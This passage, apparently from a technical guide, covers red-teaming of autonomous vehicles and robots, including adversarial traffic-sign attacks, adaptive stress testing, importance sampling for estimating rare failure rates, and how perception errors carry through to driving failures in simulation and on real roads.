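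The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, an older model called YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Counting its misses on the unaltered sign in the same way gives a "success rate" of 66.4% with no attack, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Anyone who reports such a rate should also report the miss rate for an unaltered sign.

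When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the whole car, taking its braking distance and tracker into account, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 56 km/h, a car using YOLO v5 ran the sign in every trial. The original zero, which suggested that laboratory attacks are mostly harmless on the road, was therefore partly the result of weak attacks, which can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

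The zero violation rate also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that discarded signs sooner, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in half the runs. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs even without a redesign, though the researchers give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, which favours the attack. But the simulator dropped each detection independently, and if real misses come in clusters, as they may, the tracker would lose the sign more often.

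Researchers have also tested these attacks on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports a physical attack on a commercial classification system, which its researchers describe as the first to succeed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They used four popular models from 2023 and 2024 and ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars' software was secret, so they computed three published attacks on two public detectors. They attacked stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

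The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three runs each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, both on the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to detectors other than those used to compute them.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had seen for one second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work during the whole approach. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. If an attack has the same chance x of working in each of m stretches of the approach, and the stretches are independent,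 then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. An average over frames would be 50% in both cases. When the team applied a more general version of these formulas to its own measurements, made with full access to the detectors, the rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%.

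But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without this kind of memory withstood every attack, and the car that failed twice had it. Perhaps the attacks transferred badly to detectors that the researchers couldn't inspect.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. They drove at 8 km/h for safety, so a car starting 50 metres from the sign had about 22 seconds to detect it, compared with fewer than 4 seconds at 48 km/h. If a pattern hides the sign in 90% of one-second stretches, the formula predicts that it would succeed on about 10% of the slow approaches and about two-thirds of the fast ones. Each combination was also run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

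The 6.7% is thus good evidence that a vandal can't copy a pattern from a research paper and expect it to work on any car, but weaker evidence about an attacker who buys the same model of car and spends weeks adapting the pattern to it. The team also didn't test false signs on the four cars, although by its formulas these should be the easier attack. In its calculations for public detectors that the attacker hadn't seen, one published attack created a false stop sign 64% of the time and hid a real one 12% of the time.

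## Searching a space of scenarios for failures

A red team can search ordinary traffic scenarios for failures, much as an attacker's program searches for pixels that cause a detector to make mistakes. In these scenarios nobody intends any harm, and the van fails because of an unlucky combination of speeds, positions and weather.

### Turning a scenario into numbers

In the crossing scenario from the developer's claim about rain, an adult steps out from between parked cars. The team makes this scenario searchable by replacing each fixed value with a range. The pedestrian may step out 5 to 40 metres ahead of the van, walk at 0.5 to 2.5 metres a second and carry an object up to 2 metres wide. The rain may reach 10 mm an hour, and a lorry may be parked up to 15 metres from the crossing point. Choosing one value from each of these five ranges then defines a simulation.

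With ten values for each number, the full grid takes 100,000 simulations, which is feasible. But a pedestrian may also change speed and direction while crossing. Allowing both to change every tenth of a second for five seconds adds 100 numbers to the scenario. No computer could run that grid, so an algorithm has to choose which simulations to run.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such a sequence of changes a disturbance trajectory, x. Its probability, p(x), comes from traffic data or expert judgement. The simulator computes what happens under x, and the run is a failure if it breaks a written rule, such as "the van never touches a person".

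A yes-or-no result doesn't guide the algorithm until the first collision, so most teams score each run by the miss distance, the smallest gap between the van and the person. After a run with a gap of 0.4 metres, it makes sense to try a similar scenario. The measure is crude, since a van that stops smoothly 30 centimetres from someone gets a worse score than one that speeds past a metre away. For rules with several parts, engineers can use temporal logic, a formal language from which a program computes the margin by which a run obeyed or broke the rule. The team has to rescale the measurements first, or the ones with large numbers will dominate the margin.

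### Three different goals

| Goal | What the algorithm looks for | What the team can report |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure ("falsification") | Some x for which the van fails | This can happen |
| The most likely failure | The failing x with the highest p(x) | This is the likeliest way for it to happen |
| The failure rate | The total probability of all failing x | This is how often it happens |

The first goal needs only a method that lowers the miss distance. The second also needs a model of how likely each disturbance is. The third needs runs sampled with known probabilities, so that the team can calculate a rate from them.

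Finding the most likely failure can reveal little about the total probability of failure. Suppose the van's most likely collision has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other collisions each have a probability of one in ten million. Together, the others happen once in every 1,000 crossings. A team that found only the most likely collision would have missed nearly all of the risk.

*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook due out in November, brings methods from several fields into one mathematical framework. Three of its four authors also worked on the survey. The book was already available as a free PDF when a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied some of the book's algorithms to aircraft collision avoidance.

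### Random sampling and Bayesian optimisation

The simplest method draws each scenario at random from p. Failures then occur as often as they would on the road, so the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate directly. But if the van fails once in 100,000 crossings, nearly every run ends without a failure, and the method doesn't use near misses to choose the next scenarios.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of every earlier run to choose the next scenario. It fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, which predicts the miss distance for scenarios that the team hasn't run and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose the model predicts a miss distance of 0.4 metres for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 metre for another, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a collision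 is about 0.003% in the first and 11% in the second. The algorithm therefore runs the second, adds the result to the model and chooses again.

This works well when each simulation takes a long time. According to Corso and colleagues, the usual surrogate works poorly with many parameters or many runs, so it suits the crossing described by five numbers better than the one where the pedestrian changes course 50 times. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed a version for all three goals. It searches for failures, picks out the most likely one and then estimates the failure rate.

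### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by building the scenario one moment at a time. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) illustrates this with a car that approaches a crosswalk at 40 km/h from 35 metres away while one pedestrian starts to cross.

The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The disturbance is whatever the search program controls during the next time step, which in this example is the pedestrian's movement and the noise in the car's sensors.

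Each run starts the simulator from the initial state. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the car's own software reacts. The simulator then returns how probable the disturbance was and whether the car has hit the pedestrian. The run ends when there is a collision or time runs out. Over many runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, adjusts the choices of disturbance to increase the total reward.

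The reward at each step has three cases:

- If there is a collision, the reward is 0.
- If time runs out without one, it is −α − βd, where α is a large penalty and d is the distance between the car and the pedestrian.
- At every other step, it is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total for a run that ends in a collision measures how likely that whole run was. The optional βd term guides the program towards near misses before it has found any collision.

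Suppose the pedestrian's changes of speed follow a bell curve, so a change of k standard deviations adds −k²/2 to the total, apart from a constant. In run A, the pedestrian deviates by one standard deviation in each of ten steps and the car hits him, for a total of −5. In run B, he deviates by four standard deviations in a single step and the car hits him, for a total of −8. In run C, he walks normally and the car misses him by 3 metres. With α at 100,000 and β at 10,000 per metre, the total is −130,000. Any collision therefore scores higher than any miss, and run A scores higher than run B because it is about 20 times as likely.

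For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues replace the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average. If the program adds up these distances without squaring them, run A scores −10 and run B scores −4, so the program would rank the lurch higher even though it is less likely.

The method's best-known use is in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The target failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When the search program had no access to the simulator's internal state, it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of setting the disturbances directly. The search found several categories of near collision. The researchers reported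 these to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the system's certification case.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search, an older method, so a "most likely failure" may partly reflect the algorithm. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. The team can fix that failure and search again, but it won't learn how many remain.

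### Road users trained to cause crashes

The pedestrian at the crosswalk acts alone, but a search can also control several road users at once. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trained a network to control the eight vehicles closest to a self-driving car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

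Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because very few events on a motorway affect whether there is a crash. The researchers therefore removed the 99.3% of steps in which a crash was not close to possible and trained on the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes. In one, a vehicle cut in from the front right while two others closed in from behind, leaving the car no room to escape.

That reward has no probability term, so this experiment found failures but did not estimate their rate. To estimate the rate, Feng and colleagues trained a second kind of traffic, which depends on importance sampling.

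### Importance sampling

Suppose the van hits the pedestrian in 1 of 100,000 crossings, so the failure rate P is 0.00001. If the team draws N crossings from p and counts the share that fail, the standard error of that share is √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative standard error, which for a small P is about

1/√(NP)

For this to be 10%, NP must be 100, so the team has to wait for about 100 collisions. That takes 100/0.00001, or 10 million, runs. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need more than three years.

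Importance sampling draws the scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Let F(x) be 1 if the van fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

where the sum covers all scenarios. The second form is the average of F(x) × p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The team therefore estimates P by

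(1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

A failure that is 500 times as common under q gets a weight of 1/500 in the average. The average is correct only if q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

Suppose the van fails only when the pedestrian carries a dark umbrella in heavy rain. Such crossings make up 1 in 1,000, and the van fails in 1% of them. The team chooses q so that half the simulated crossings are of this kind, which gives each of them a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are of this kind, and the van fails in about 100 of those. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate of 0.001 × 0.01. Its relative standard error is about 10%, as before, but with 1/500 as many runs.

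Now suppose the van also has a fault that the team doesn't know about: in dry weather, it hits people carrying wardrobes. This happens once in every 50,000 crossings, which raises the true failure rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003. The other half of the team's runs are ordinary crossings, each with a weight of about 2. The expected number of wardrobe collisions in these 10,000 runs is 0.2. About 82% of the time, the team sees none and reports a rate of 0.00001, a third of the true rate, with a small margin of error. If one does occur, that single run adds 2/20,000 = 0.0001 to the estimate, making it almost four times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many evaluations, even though almost every individual evaluation is far off.

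Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights, or for an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative) far below the actual number. These checks help, but they can miss a case like this one, where every observed failure has the same tiny weight and the usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 10,000 out of 20,000, which looks adequate. It would be safer to report the ordinary half separately, because even with no failures in 10,000 ordinary crossings, the failure rate there could still be 3 in 10,000, far above the headline estimate. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from a NASA research centre, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) similarly warn that speeding up a test can make its probabilities misleading.

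The ideal q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every run would then have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would be enough to estimate it. Building this q requires already knowing P, but algorithms can approach it in stages. Multilevel splitting, for example, first estimates how often the gap falls below 5 metres, then how often it falls below 3 metres among those runs, and so on down to a collision. If there are five stages and each has a probability of 10%, the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000, but the team never has to wait for an event rarer than 1 in 10.

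Recent work is mostly about better ways to find q. *Enhanced Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a normalising flow, a network that converts simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution, and searches over the simple numbers. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses a surrogate model to guide the tests and importance sampling to turn the results into a failure probability.

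### A thousand times fewer tests

In Feng and colleagues' second kind of traffic, vehicles drive as real drivers do in recorded data, except that selected vehicles, at selected moments, make an adversarial manoeuvre with a probability that the network has learned. If a real driver would cut in with a probability of 0.001 and the trained one does so with 0.2, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.005. At every other moment, the two probabilities are equal and the weight doesn't change. Limiting the changes to selected moments is important because the weight is a product over all time steps. If the traffic were slightly unnatural at every step, with a ratio of 0.9, the weight after 100 steps would be about 0.00003.

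The researchers counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
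| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The result in the first row is the most convincing because it was checked against 234 million plain simulations. The two methods agreed on the crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the estimates. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because uneven weights make some crashes much less informative than others.

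The last two rows warrant more caution. The car was real, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, but the traffic around it was virtual. Nobody ran 25 million plain tests on a track, so the estimate from 156 tests has not been checked against one from plain testing. If the trained traffic rarely produced some important kind of crash, the estimated crash rate could look precise and still be too low. Feng and colleagues saw something like this in simulation, where an earlier way of training the traffic led to underestimates of the crash rate.

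The counts also leave out the computation needed to train the traffic. A developer can reuse the trained traffic for several software versions, since it tested a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation without being retrained. The tests varied only other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the crash rate doesn't cover rain or pedestrians with umbrellas. Like any simulated rate, it also depends on how realistic the simulator and the traffic data are.

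### Deforming objects until the robot fails

The shape of an object can be a search parameter too. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for small changes to everyday objects that make a robot arm fail.

The program represents an object as a mesh of triangles. It moves a few points on the surface, called handles, keeps others, called anchors, in place, and calculates a smooth deformation of the rest. A person chooses the handles, or a vision-language model suggests them from pictures of the object. The search starts with a random set of handle movements, builds each deformed object and has the robot attempt the task with it in simulation from many starting positions. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures, copies them, changes some of their handles at random and repeats. The search uses only the robot's success rate and needs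 no access to the network's internals.

Each drop below is a share of the nominal success rate, measured on the worst shape the search found. For the second column, the team also limited how far the handles could move on average.

| Task | Drop in success | Drop with limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, robot receives exact positions | 74% | 61% |
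| Inserting a plug, robot receives 3D points | 72% | 43% |

The vision-language model chose the handles for grasping, and a person chose them for the other tasks. The search itself accounts for only part of these drops in success. When the team deformed the household objects at random using the same handles, the worst shapes still lowered success by 65%, so the grasping network was quite sensitive to shape in general. Picking the worst of many shapes also exaggerates the drop, because some shapes will have had unlucky trials.

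The hardware tests avoid that last problem because the team measured the chosen shapes again. They 3D-printed two deformed plugs and tried each 40 times with a real arm. Success fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% with the deformed ones, close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. In 20 trials each, success fell from 80% to 30% with a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a deformed screwdriver. This is good evidence that these failures are real, but it covers only four shapes, and the team cautions that other tasks may transfer less well.

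Goel and colleagues then retrained the plug-inserting network separately on each deformed plug. On the real arm, success rose to 90% and 82.5%. They report that performance with the normal plug did not get worse, but in simulation it fell from 96% to 87.5% after retraining on the first deformed plug. They tested each retrained network on the deformed plug it had trained on, so the gain may not extend to others.

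### When the scenario is absurd

A search that only minimises distance can find implausible scenarios, such as a pedestrian who sprints backwards into the side of a parked van, because its objective does not reward plausible behaviour. A developer may fairly object to the results of such a search.

One remedy is to add likelihood to the score, as adaptive stress testing does. Corso and colleagues also describe a simpler version that subtracts λp(x) from the miss distance, where the team chooses λ. For long scenarios, log p(x) is more practical than p(x), because if each of 50 steps has a probability of 0.1, the whole run has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and λ would have to be enormous to make any difference. A search can also penalise adversarial drivers who break traffic laws, although real drivers break them too and the van has to handle that.

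All of this depends on p. If the pedestrian model treats movement in each tenth of a second as independent, it may give a higher probability to a man who twitches back and forth than to one who turns round because he forgot his keys. The team should compare the failures the model rates as likely with recordings of real people. It should also be wary of discarding rare scenarios, because a fleet of 10,000 vans that each meet 100 pedestrians a day will have a one-in-a-million encounter about once a day.

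A plausible scenario can also make a collision unavoidable. At 30 km/h, a van that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7.5 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time if a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. At 20 km/h, the same van would stop in about 4 metres. A careful driver might have slowed down beside a row of parked cars, so before discarding the collision as unavoidable, the team should test whether the van could have avoided it by acting well before the pedestrian appeared.

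A competent reference system can do this, as the rule-based planner did for Fail2Drive. Corso and colleagues describe a related method for perception. The team runs the search once with perfect perception and once with the worst possible perception. The network isn't to blame if the van crashes even with perfect perception, and it doesn't matter in scenarios where the van stays safe even with the worst. The team then looks for perception errors only in the remaining scenarios. The retrained plug network happened to provide a check of this kind, since its 90% success showed that the deformed plug still fitted the socket. Goel and colleagues report no equivalent for the bottle and the screwdriver, which may simply have become harder to hold.

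These filters are appropriate when the team wants failures that the developers can fix. If it wants to estimate how often people will get hurt, it should keep the unavoidable collisions, since they injure people too. For that estimate, it doesn't need to filter out absurd scenarios, such as a person sprinting backwards, because importance sampling already gives them a weight close to zero.

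## From perception error to system failure

After finding a perception error, a red team has to trace its effect on the van's movements to learn whether it matters. The rest of the stack may correct the error, be unaffected by it or make it worse.

### How an error travels

A tracker usually sits between the detector and the planner, linking detections of the same object from one frame to the next. If the detector misses a parked lorry for one frame, the tracker can carry its last position forward so that the planner still receives it. Trackers also filter out false detections. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated driving stack in which the planner received only objects that the tracker had followed for four frames in a row, so a false detection that lasted three frames had no effect.

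The same rule can turn one missed detection into a collision. Suppose the van processes ten frames a second and is driving at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. If the detector finds him in every frame, the tracker passes his position to the planner after 0.3 seconds, when the van has covered 2.5 metres. The van needs about 7.5 metres more to react and stop, so it stops 2 metres short of him. If the detector misses him in the third frame, the tracker starts counting again and the planner receives his position 0.3 seconds later. Only 7 metres then remain, and the van hits him at about 9 km/h.

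On the same trip, the detector might miss a parked car in a side street for 16 seconds. The van was never going to turn into that street, so it would have driven the same way with a perfect detector. If errors were scored by counting missed frames, this one would still score 160 times as bad as the single miss.

In closed loop, feedback can also enlarge an error. Zhu, Qu and colleagues measured this in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), using a publicly released planner that relies on a front camera. They trained it further on recorded drives, partly by rewarding complete planned trajectories that scored well. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop tests, where a video model generated the camera images, its success rate fell from 82% to 78% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 12%. The closed-loop test had only 90 events of four seconds each, so the collision rates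 represent roughly 4 and 11 collisions.

The cause was a small bias in speed. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so it carries out only the beginning of each one. After the extra training, the beginning of each plan was 0.7 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. The open-loop score was almost insensitive to this bias. When the researchers made the start of recorded human trajectories one metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001. In closed loop, each new plan starts from the speed that the last one produced. If the bias stayed the same, seven plans would add almost 18 km/h.

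Zhu and colleagues then trained the planner on the speeds that resulted from its own earlier plans. The bias nearly disappeared, and the success rate rose to 95%. On a second set of drives, rewarding complete trajectories did not hurt closed-loop performance, so the two kinds of score don't always conflict. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, that two driving models with the same prediction error on recordings can drive very differently.

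After a crash, the team wants to know which module caused it. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a method that measures each module's error separately. For example, it measures the controller's error by comparing the vehicle's actual movement with the planned movement. A controller that accurately follows a bad plan therefore scores well, and the team can look for the fault in an earlier module.

### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

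Testing every perturbed detector in closed loop takes a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for scores that use recorded data but give more weight to errors that would change how the vehicle drives. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced the best-known of these, planning KL-divergence (PKL).

They first trained a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it during the last two. The network divides the surroundings into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each square a probability. To score a detector, the evaluator runs the network twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities for one future moment, the difference between them is

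D = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum covers all squares x. PKL adds up D over the future moments, so a perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose there are only two squares, one where the van ends up if it stops and one where it ends up if it drives on. Given the true objects, which include a pedestrian ahead, the network assigns a 90% probability to stopping. If the detector misses her, that probability falls to 10%, and D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector finds her but misses a car parked behind the van, the probability might fall only to 88%, and D is about 0.002.

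Philion and colleagues found that PKL penalises missed objects more if they are close or moving fast, although nobody wrote a rule for this. A standard score, the nuScenes Detection Score, stayed about the same whichever objects were missing. The researchers then picked 75 scenes in which the two scores disagreed about which set of errors was more dangerous, and asked people online to judge. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL, but some of the comments suggest that people had misunderstood the task and thought the car had actually crashed.

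A more basic problem is that a large change of plan isn't necessarily a bad one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. Its plan changes a lot, but the detour does little harm. If the car instead slightly misjudges the position of a real cone, its plan may hardly change, and it hits the cone.

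Their alternative applies to planners that assign each possible action a cost and choose the action with the lowest cost. It splits a perception error into a part that changes the comparison between actions and a part that doesn't, and counts only the first. In their example, a car 2 metres wide can either drive on or brake hard. Braking always costs 5. Driving on costs 10 if there is a cone within a metre of the car's centre line, and nothing otherwise. The cone is actually 2 to 3 metres to the left, so the car should drive on. If perception places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, it appears to be in the way and the car brakes unnecessarily. A 5-metre error that moved the cone from the car's left to its right would not count, because driving on would still cost nothing.

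Both scores depend on the planner they use, so an error that is harmless with one planner may be serious with another. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) therefore argues that such a score shouldn't rely on any specific planner. That makes sense for a public ranking of detectors, but a red team testing one particular van should use the van's own planner if it has access to it.

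Without access, the team can at least calculate how hard the van would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this for each missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, a van travelling at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / [2(R − vt)]

A car travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 0.9 metres per second squared to stop in time if the detector finds the object 40 metres away, and at 4.6 if it finds it only at 10 metres. Kaul and colleagues treat 4 or more as critical. For phantoms, they multiply the average braking by its duration. One phantom in their data stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but it would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total.

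Across three perception systems and two sets of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the errors were below the critical thresholds. Many of the errors above the thresholds were false alarms, because the calculation ignores lanes. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical weren't in the vehicle's path, and half of these were more than about 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors worth examining, not to certify a system.

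To test how well such scores predict driving, Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into their simulated stack, one at a time, and drove each along 36 routes. Instead of PKL, they tested a simpler planner-aware score, the average distance between the path planned with the true objects and the path planned with the detected ones. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the simulator results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

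| Score from recorded data | Correlation with driving quality | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Distance between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | Lower than unweighted | 0.96 |

The planner-aware score did worst at predicting collisions, possibly because it averages over every frame of a route, which hides the few frames that lead to a crash. The experiment used only one planner, and 16 detectors are too few to settle the smaller differences. But a red team shouldn't assume that a score predicts crashes better just because it uses a planner.

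### 72 perturbations and a real car

All these scores come from recordings or simulations. In the July 2026 study discussed earlier, Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested their perturbations on a real street. They applied 72 camera and LiDAR perturbations, mostly from the public libraries, to two driving systems installed in a Volkswagen Passat.

The camera system is a single steering network trained on 150 drives. The LiDAR system is modular. It finds objects, uses a map to plan a path around them, and passes the path to a controller.

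The street was 450 metres long and open to the public, with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. It had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The team tested each perturbation in up to three stages:

- On recorded data, they applied it to a two-minute drive and measured how much the steering commands changed, or what share of the detected objects the LiDAR system still found.
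- On the car's own computers, they replayed recorded data and measured how long the perturbation took to compute.
- On the street, they applied it to the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. They started with the highest severity and tried milder ones only if the car failed.

The second stage was necessary because a slow perturbation would add a delay that confounds the road test. The camera delivers 30 images a second, so the software has 33 milliseconds to perturb each one. Zoom blur took 290 milliseconds, during which the car moves 1.6 metres. If the car then left the road, nobody could tell whether the blur or the delay caused it. The limit for LiDAR was 200 milliseconds per scan, but two of the snow models took 22 and 36 seconds.

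These limits excluded 5 camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations from the road tests. The camera system was therefore never tested on the road in simulated fog or falling rain, two of the conditions developers would most want to know about. The LiDAR system failed in simulated fog at all three severities. But the only fog simulation fast enough for the road tests was the team's own simple rule, which is harsher than the slower physical models, so we can't tell whether the car would also have failed in more realistic fog.

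### What carried over to the road

The team compared the stages using rank correlation, which is 1 if the perturbations have the same order under two measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many of the five worst cases on recorded data were among the five worst on the road.

| System | Measure on recorded data | Measure on the road | Rank correlation | Shared among the worst five |
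|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Average steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 | 0 |
| Camera | Largest steering error | Unsteadiness of the steering | 0.48 | 1 |
| LiDAR | Lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 | 2 |
| LiDAR | Error in objects' positions | Distance from the normal path | 0.17 | 1 |

The first three correlations are moderate and unlikely to be due to chance, but the last could easily be due to chance. Perturbations that caused larger errors on recorded data were thus more likely to cause failures on the road, but a team that road-tested only those with the largest errors would have missed many of the failures.

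Perception errors measured on recorded data can be misleading about how the car will drive, as two LiDAR perturbations show. With impulse noise, which displaces some of the laser points, the system kept 96% of its detections on average, and object positions were off by at most 7 centimetres. On the road, however, the car failed at all three severities. With random deletion of laser points, the system kept only 74% of its detections, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity. The camera system showed a similar mismatch. Simulated raindrops on the lens caused eight times the average steering error of a filter that sharpens edges, but the car completed the route with the raindrops and collided when the filter was applied.

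Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that flicker explains many of the LiDAR failures. During the drives, parked cars briefly vanished from the object list and reappeared, so the planner may have steered towards a gap that wasn't there or kept changing its path. This is plausible, and it would explain why a high average detection rate didn't prevent the failures. Their direct measurement is less helpful because it covers only the runs in which the car didn't fail. In those runs, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres. A stronger test would replay the failed runs in a simulator with the missing detections filled in and check whether the collisions disappear.

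The location of an error also mattered. Failures of the camera system clustered in five places, including a bend where the car had to steer past parked cars. The same steering error might have had no effect on an open, straight road, so the ranking of perturbations could be quite different on another street.

The lack of overlap between the camera system's two lists is also weaker evidence than it seems. The team apparently drove each combination of perturbation and severity only once, so each combination's failure rate could only be 0% or 100%. Dozens failed and tied for worst, so the top five on the road list may be partly arbitrary.

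Other studies have found closer agreement between results on recorded data and results in closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark, although it had complete data for only eight driving systems, and some of them ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Like the study by Schreier and colleagues, it compared different systems, some of which are better than others at everything. A red team has to rank perturbations of the same system, which is harder.

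The study doesn't show whether cameras or LiDAR are more robust, because the two systems tested also differed in design: the camera system was a single network, while the LiDAR system was modular. The camera system failed in many ways, such as steering wildly at the start and turning too little in bends, whereas the LiDAR system mostly had collisions. Either the sensor or the design could explain this difference. To separate them, the team would need to test a modular camera system or a single network that steers from LiDAR data.

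### Retraining on the perturbations

The team then tried to repair the camera system. They made one copy of every training image, applied a randomly chosen perturbation and severity to it, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They drove the old and new versions along the full route, three times in normal conditions and three times in each of four real adverse conditions.

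| Real condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the adverse conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed only 1. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, and the team alternated between the two versions so that a change in the weather wouldn't favour one of them. The retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions, so retraining had no obvious downside. The result is especially encouraging because the network faced real disturbances on the road after training on many crude imitations.

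The cause of the improvement is less clear. Retraining doubled the number of images, and the team didn't train a third network on an equal number of ordinary images, or with a common technique such as randomly changing the brightness. A stronger system would also have less to gain than the original network, which was fragile enough to fail twice on a road that was merely wet.

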